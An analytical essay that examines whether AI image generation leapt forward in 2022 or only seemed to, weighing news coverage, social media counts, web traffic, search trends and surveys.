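Roose wrote in the column that AI progress sometimes feels like "the flick of a switch", but his reporting also points to other explanations. He wrote that progress used to be obvious mainly to insiders who read research papers, and that companies were developing many of the biggest models behind closed doors. Jack Clark, a co-chair of Stanford's AI Index, said that even laypeople could now sense the difference. These accounts fit the explanation that progress suddenly became more visible to the public. Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, told Roose that AI systems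 can quickly go "from adorable and useless toys to very powerful products", which is closer to the explanation that the systems crossed a threshold of quality.

Other writers in 2022 also mixed novelty with history:

- **August 10:** Axios' *AI-generated digital art spurs debate about news illustrations* (2022) called Midjourney and DALL-E 2 "new AI systems".
- **October 20:** The Fix's *What AI image generators can do for newsrooms* (2022) described DALL-E 2 as an updated version of the original. It also told readers to join the waitlist, which OpenAI had dropped three weeks earlier.
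- **November 11:** A writer for Poynter (2022) had heard about generative AI "for some time" but had expected it to matter only in the distant future. After a few hours with the tools, the writer concluded that "that future is here".
- **December 31:** Pepi (2022), looking back on the year for the art magazine Frieze, called DALL-E 2 an upgrade and mentioned a 2018 deepfake of Barack Obama made with older technology.

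DeepLearning.AI's review of the year, *Synthetic Images Everywhere*, credited a "new generation" of generators with taking the technology mainstream. It also traced diffusion models back to 2015 and explained that they had stayed in the background for years. (It got one part of the history wrong, describing the first DALL-E as a GAN.)

These articles are too few to represent a year of coverage, but they are evidence against the simplest version of the claim, that the press presented image generators as if they had no predecessors. Several writers mentioned DALL-E 2's predecessor, the original DALL-E from January 2021. Comparing the two makes the improvement look larger and more sudden than a comparison with the more recent GLIDE would have.

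### What researchers know about the framing

Little systematic research covers the months of 2022 when image generators were being released. *Thirteen Ways of Looking at an Algorithm* (Kessler, Ponniah and colleagues, 2024) examines news and trade publications from November 2022 to October 2023, so it misses almost all of those releases. *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (2024) also concentrates on coverage after ChatGPT's release. The thesis *Media portrayal of AI-generated art as possessing or lacking cultural capital* looks at reactions to works that sold at major auctions or won competitions, when AI art was most likely to make headlines.

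*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) uses a larger sample of 5,846 news articles, with 49,120 sentences that mention AI. Software labeled the kinds of situation each sentence described, such as someone making a statement or writing a text. The paper reports that AI-generated images entered public discussion before AI-generated text, which fits the order of the releases, but it mainly examines how coverage changed with ChatGPT.

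Mukherjee-Gandhi and Muellerklein (2025), in *When Algorithms Meet Artists*, studied AI art specifically. They ran Google searches such as "AI art impact on artists" and collected 125 documents from 2013 to 2025, including news articles, podcasts, legal filings and research papers. They cut these into 1,736 passages of about 250 words, used a language model to place similar passages near one another, and had software sort them into 20 topics. Six readers, two of them people and four of them language models, then interpreted the topics, which the researchers combined into five themes:

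| Theme | Share of passages |
|---|---|
| Philosophy of creativity | 38.1% |
| Practice and teaching | 34.8% |
| History of the technology | 14.7% |
| Governance and rights | 7.5% |
| Institutions and markets | 4.9% |

On this evidence, public discussion focused more on whether machines can be creative than on who owns what they produce. But the collection has only 125 documents from thirteen years, fewer than ten a year, and the shortest period the researchers used to check their findings was 2022 to 2025. The collection also reflects what Google ranked highly when they searched, which may not be what people read in 2022.

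Mukherjee-Gandhi and Muellerklein cite Bøgh (2025), which found that news media tend to reduce AI art to a choice between "threat" and "tool". The pair analyzed survey answers from 252 American artists and found that only 41.3% fitted neatly into either camp. This is a reasonable criticism of the coverage, but it doesn't directly show whether AI art jumped in 2022, because a journalist can call a generator a threat or a tool without implying anything about how quickly it improved. Nobody seems to have measured how often stories in 2022 presented the generators' abilities as new or mentioned earlier systems.

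### How many people posted

Researchers have counted social media posts more thoroughly than news stories. *Public Perception of Generative AI on Twitter* (Miyazaki, Murayama and colleagues, 2023) analyzes English-language posts that named a generative AI tool between January 2019 and March 26, 2023. After retweets, suspected bots and irrelevant matches were removed, about 3.07 million posts from 1.08 million users remained. *Linguistic Landscape of Generative AI Perception* (Murayama, Miyazaki and colleagues, 2024) extends the work to 14 languages and about 6.9 million posts, from June 2020 to May 2, 2023.

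| Tool | Posts in English | Posts in 14 languages |
|---|---|---|
| Midjourney | 350,419 | 898,784 |
| DALL-E and DALL-E 2 | 244,373 | 410,862 |
| Stable Diffusion | 230,264 | 572,160 |
| DALL-E mini (Craiyon) | 34,465 | 84,797 |
| ChatGPT | 1,751,065 | 4,376,767 |

When the English collection ended, ChatGPT had been out for less than four months but had drawn twice as many posts as the image generators combined. Murayama and colleagues suggest that image tools appealed mainly to early adopters and people with a strong interest in technology, while ChatGPT reached the general public.

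The totals are less useful for showing when people became excited. Miyazaki and colleagues excluded posts about a tool if they were written before its release, but they dated DALL-E 2's release to July 20, 2022, when OpenAI began inviting a million people. If they applied the rule strictly, they excluded posts naming "DALL-E 2" from the three months after its announcement, although posts that just said "DALL-E" would have been kept. They also dated DALL-E mini's release to April 2022, nine months after its first demo.

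To track interest in AI as a whole, the same researchers used a 10% sample of Twitter to count the users who posted #AI or #ArtificialIntelligence each week. The number stayed roughly level until about December 2022, then rose rapidly. This suggests that the image generators did not greatly increase general discussion of AI, although people sharing generated pictures had little reason to add #AI.

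The subjects of those posts changed earlier, with art and NFTs (digital certificates of ownership, often attached to pictures) gaining share most sharply in early 2022. Miyazaki and colleagues link the rise to Midjourney and DALL-E 2, but the link is uncertain because they grouped art with NFTs, which were also booming around then.

In *TWIGMA*, Chen and Zou (2023) counted images rather than mentions, using 19 Twitter hashtags, such as #aiart and #dalle2, to gather 805,650 images posted between January 2021 and March 2023. They describe "steady growth" in posts with AI images, which suggests that the public did not discover the technology overnight. Some hashtags named tools that did not exist until 2022, which would exaggerate growth that year. Chen and Zou could also download only images that were still online in April 2023, and older posts had had more time to disappear, which would make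 the early counts too low. Both biases should make growth look steeper, which strengthens the evidence that it was steady, although they did not formally test for a jump.

Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* measures sentiment in 2.74 million social media posts from 2022. On a scale from −100 (all negative) to +100 (all positive), sentiment toward DALL-E rose from 0 in the first quarter to 42 in the second, when OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, then fell to 21 by the fourth. By the end of the year, ChatGPT accounted for over half of the conversation about AI models.

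### Website visits and searches

Visits to OpenAI's website rose sharply before most people could use DALL-E 2. Similarweb's *DALL-E Image Generator Generates Attention for OpenAI* estimates that the site had 16.8 million visits in June 2022, more than eleven times as many as a year earlier. About 30% of them, or 5 million, were for information about DALL-E 2. In July, when OpenAI began sending out a million invitations, traffic was only about seven times as high as a year earlier.

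The DALL-E 2 sign-up page had its busiest day on June 10, with over 242,000 visits. At the time, OpenAI was admitting up to 1,000 people a week. Similarweb notes that The Verge published an enthusiastic story about DALL-E 2 that day, but DALL-E mini was also spreading across Twitter, so the story may not have caused the peak.

Search data are harder to read because Google Trends doesn't publish the number of searches. As Stewart (2023), in *How popular is ChatGPT?*, explains, it scales each graph to its own peak:

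$$\text{index} = 100 \times \frac{\text{search volume at that time}}{\text{highest search volume in the graph}}$$

Miyazaki and colleagues found that searches for AI were roughly flat until ChatGPT, but their graph includes the ChatGPT peak, which could hide a real rise before it. Suppose searches doubled from 5 units to 10 in the summer of 2022, then reached 50 after ChatGPT. If a graph's highest point is set to 100, the summer rise goes from 50 to 100 on a graph that ends in November 2022, but only from 10 to 20 on one that runs into 2023, where it looks like a small bump. Stewart found that worldwide searches about AI roughly tripled between the announcement of DALL-E 2's beta and February 2023, but that period also includes ChatGPT's release.

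USA Art News reports that searches for "artificial intelligence art" grew 1,200% in 2022, and IT-Online reports growth of over 5,000% for "ai art". These percentages can mislead, because both could start from very few searches. *These are the words, movies and people that Americans searched for* (Archie, 2022) lists the ten most popular US searches of 2022. Wordle came first, and no image generator made the list.

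Wikipedia page views would avoid the scaling problem because they are actual counts. However, the prominent figure is from 2023, too late to measure attention in 2022. Axios' *ChatGPT was Wikipedia's most viewed article of 2023* (2023) gives 49.5 million views for ChatGPT's article that year.

The timeline below sets these figures beside the releases and the measured gains.

| Date | Event | Measured quality | Attention |
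|---|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | OpenAI shows DALL-E | Well ahead of DF-GAN | A "burst of publicity" |
| December 2021 | OpenAI describes GLIDE | Far ahead of DALL-E | Not tracked in the Twitter counts |
| April 2022 | OpenAI announces DALL-E 2 | Level with GLIDE on photorealism, but more varied | 7,600 people post in a week |
| June 2022 | DALL-E mini spreads | Well below DALL-E 2 | Sign-ups for DALL-E 2 peak |
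| July 2022 | Midjourney opens and OpenAI expands access | No matching test | OpenAI's traffic growth slows |
| August 2022 | Stability AI releases Stable Diffusion | No better than DALL-E 2 in a small test | No dated count |
| From November 30, 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | Not an image generator | Posts and searches about AI surge |

Attention did not follow measured quality closely. The clearest gain in quality came with GLIDE, but attention peaked in June, while a much weaker tool was spreading. These data can show when people noticed image generators, but not why they noticed or how good the images were.

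### Did the coverage create the sense of a leap?

An experiment by Brewer and colleagues shows that framing can change opinions. In December 2022 they surveyed 1,035 Americans. They showed most of them one of four real tweets about AI art, showed the rest none, and measured support for AI art on a scale from 0 to 4. A tweet arguing that AI art is real art raised support by 0.23 points, and one from a worried artist lowered it by 0.28. A New York Times tweet giving both sides of the state fair dispute had no clear effect.

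These changes are modest and were measured immediately after people read a single message. The researchers didn't ask whether progress seemed sudden, so the experiment shows that framing can affect approval but not that it made people perceive a leap.

Press coverage of DALL-E 2 came before public use because almost nobody could try it in April, but social media users were discussing DALL-E mini and the state fair prize before reporters covered them. Axios' newsroom debate also began with a Twitter post, by the investor Brian Rumao, who had used DALL-E 2 to imitate the site's illustrations.

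Roose and the Poynter writer both described being amazed when they tried the generators themselves, even though the Poynter writer had known about the technology for some time. Their amazement came from using the tools rather than from press coverage, but their articles may have passed it on to readers.

In the Finnish survey by Oppenlaender and colleagues, people who had tried a generator rated the technology's future importance lower than people who had not. Among the artists studied by Mukherjee-Gandhi and Muellerklein, 29.7% of those who had used AI art models saw AI as both a threat and a positive development, compared with 10.9% of those who had not. Neither survey can show that use caused the difference, because people chose whether to try the tools.

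### How many people had seen or tried a generator

Twelve of the 35 people in the Finnish survey had used an image generator by the fall of 2022. Seven had tried DALL-E mini, five DALL-E 2, three Dream and two Stable Diffusion, and some had used more than one. The twelve users had written an average of about 20 prompts each. The survey's respondents were mostly students who had attended a science event, so the share of users among the general public was probably lower.

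Fewer people had seen AI art than the excitement online suggested. In a YouGov poll from around spring 2023, 27% of Americans said they had seen AI artwork, though others may have seen some without realizing it. In August 2022, Kirn had told readers that they had almost certainly seen a torrent of it. That may have been true of people who read music-technology sites.

In a December 2022 survey, the Pew Research Center came closest to asking directly about a leap in AI art. Brewer and colleagues report that 20% of respondents considered AI that makes images from keywords a major advance for the visual arts, and another 26% considered it a minor one. A major advance need not be sudden, but the result suggests that the astonishment of 2022 was strongest among a minority who followed the technology, used it or felt threatened by it.
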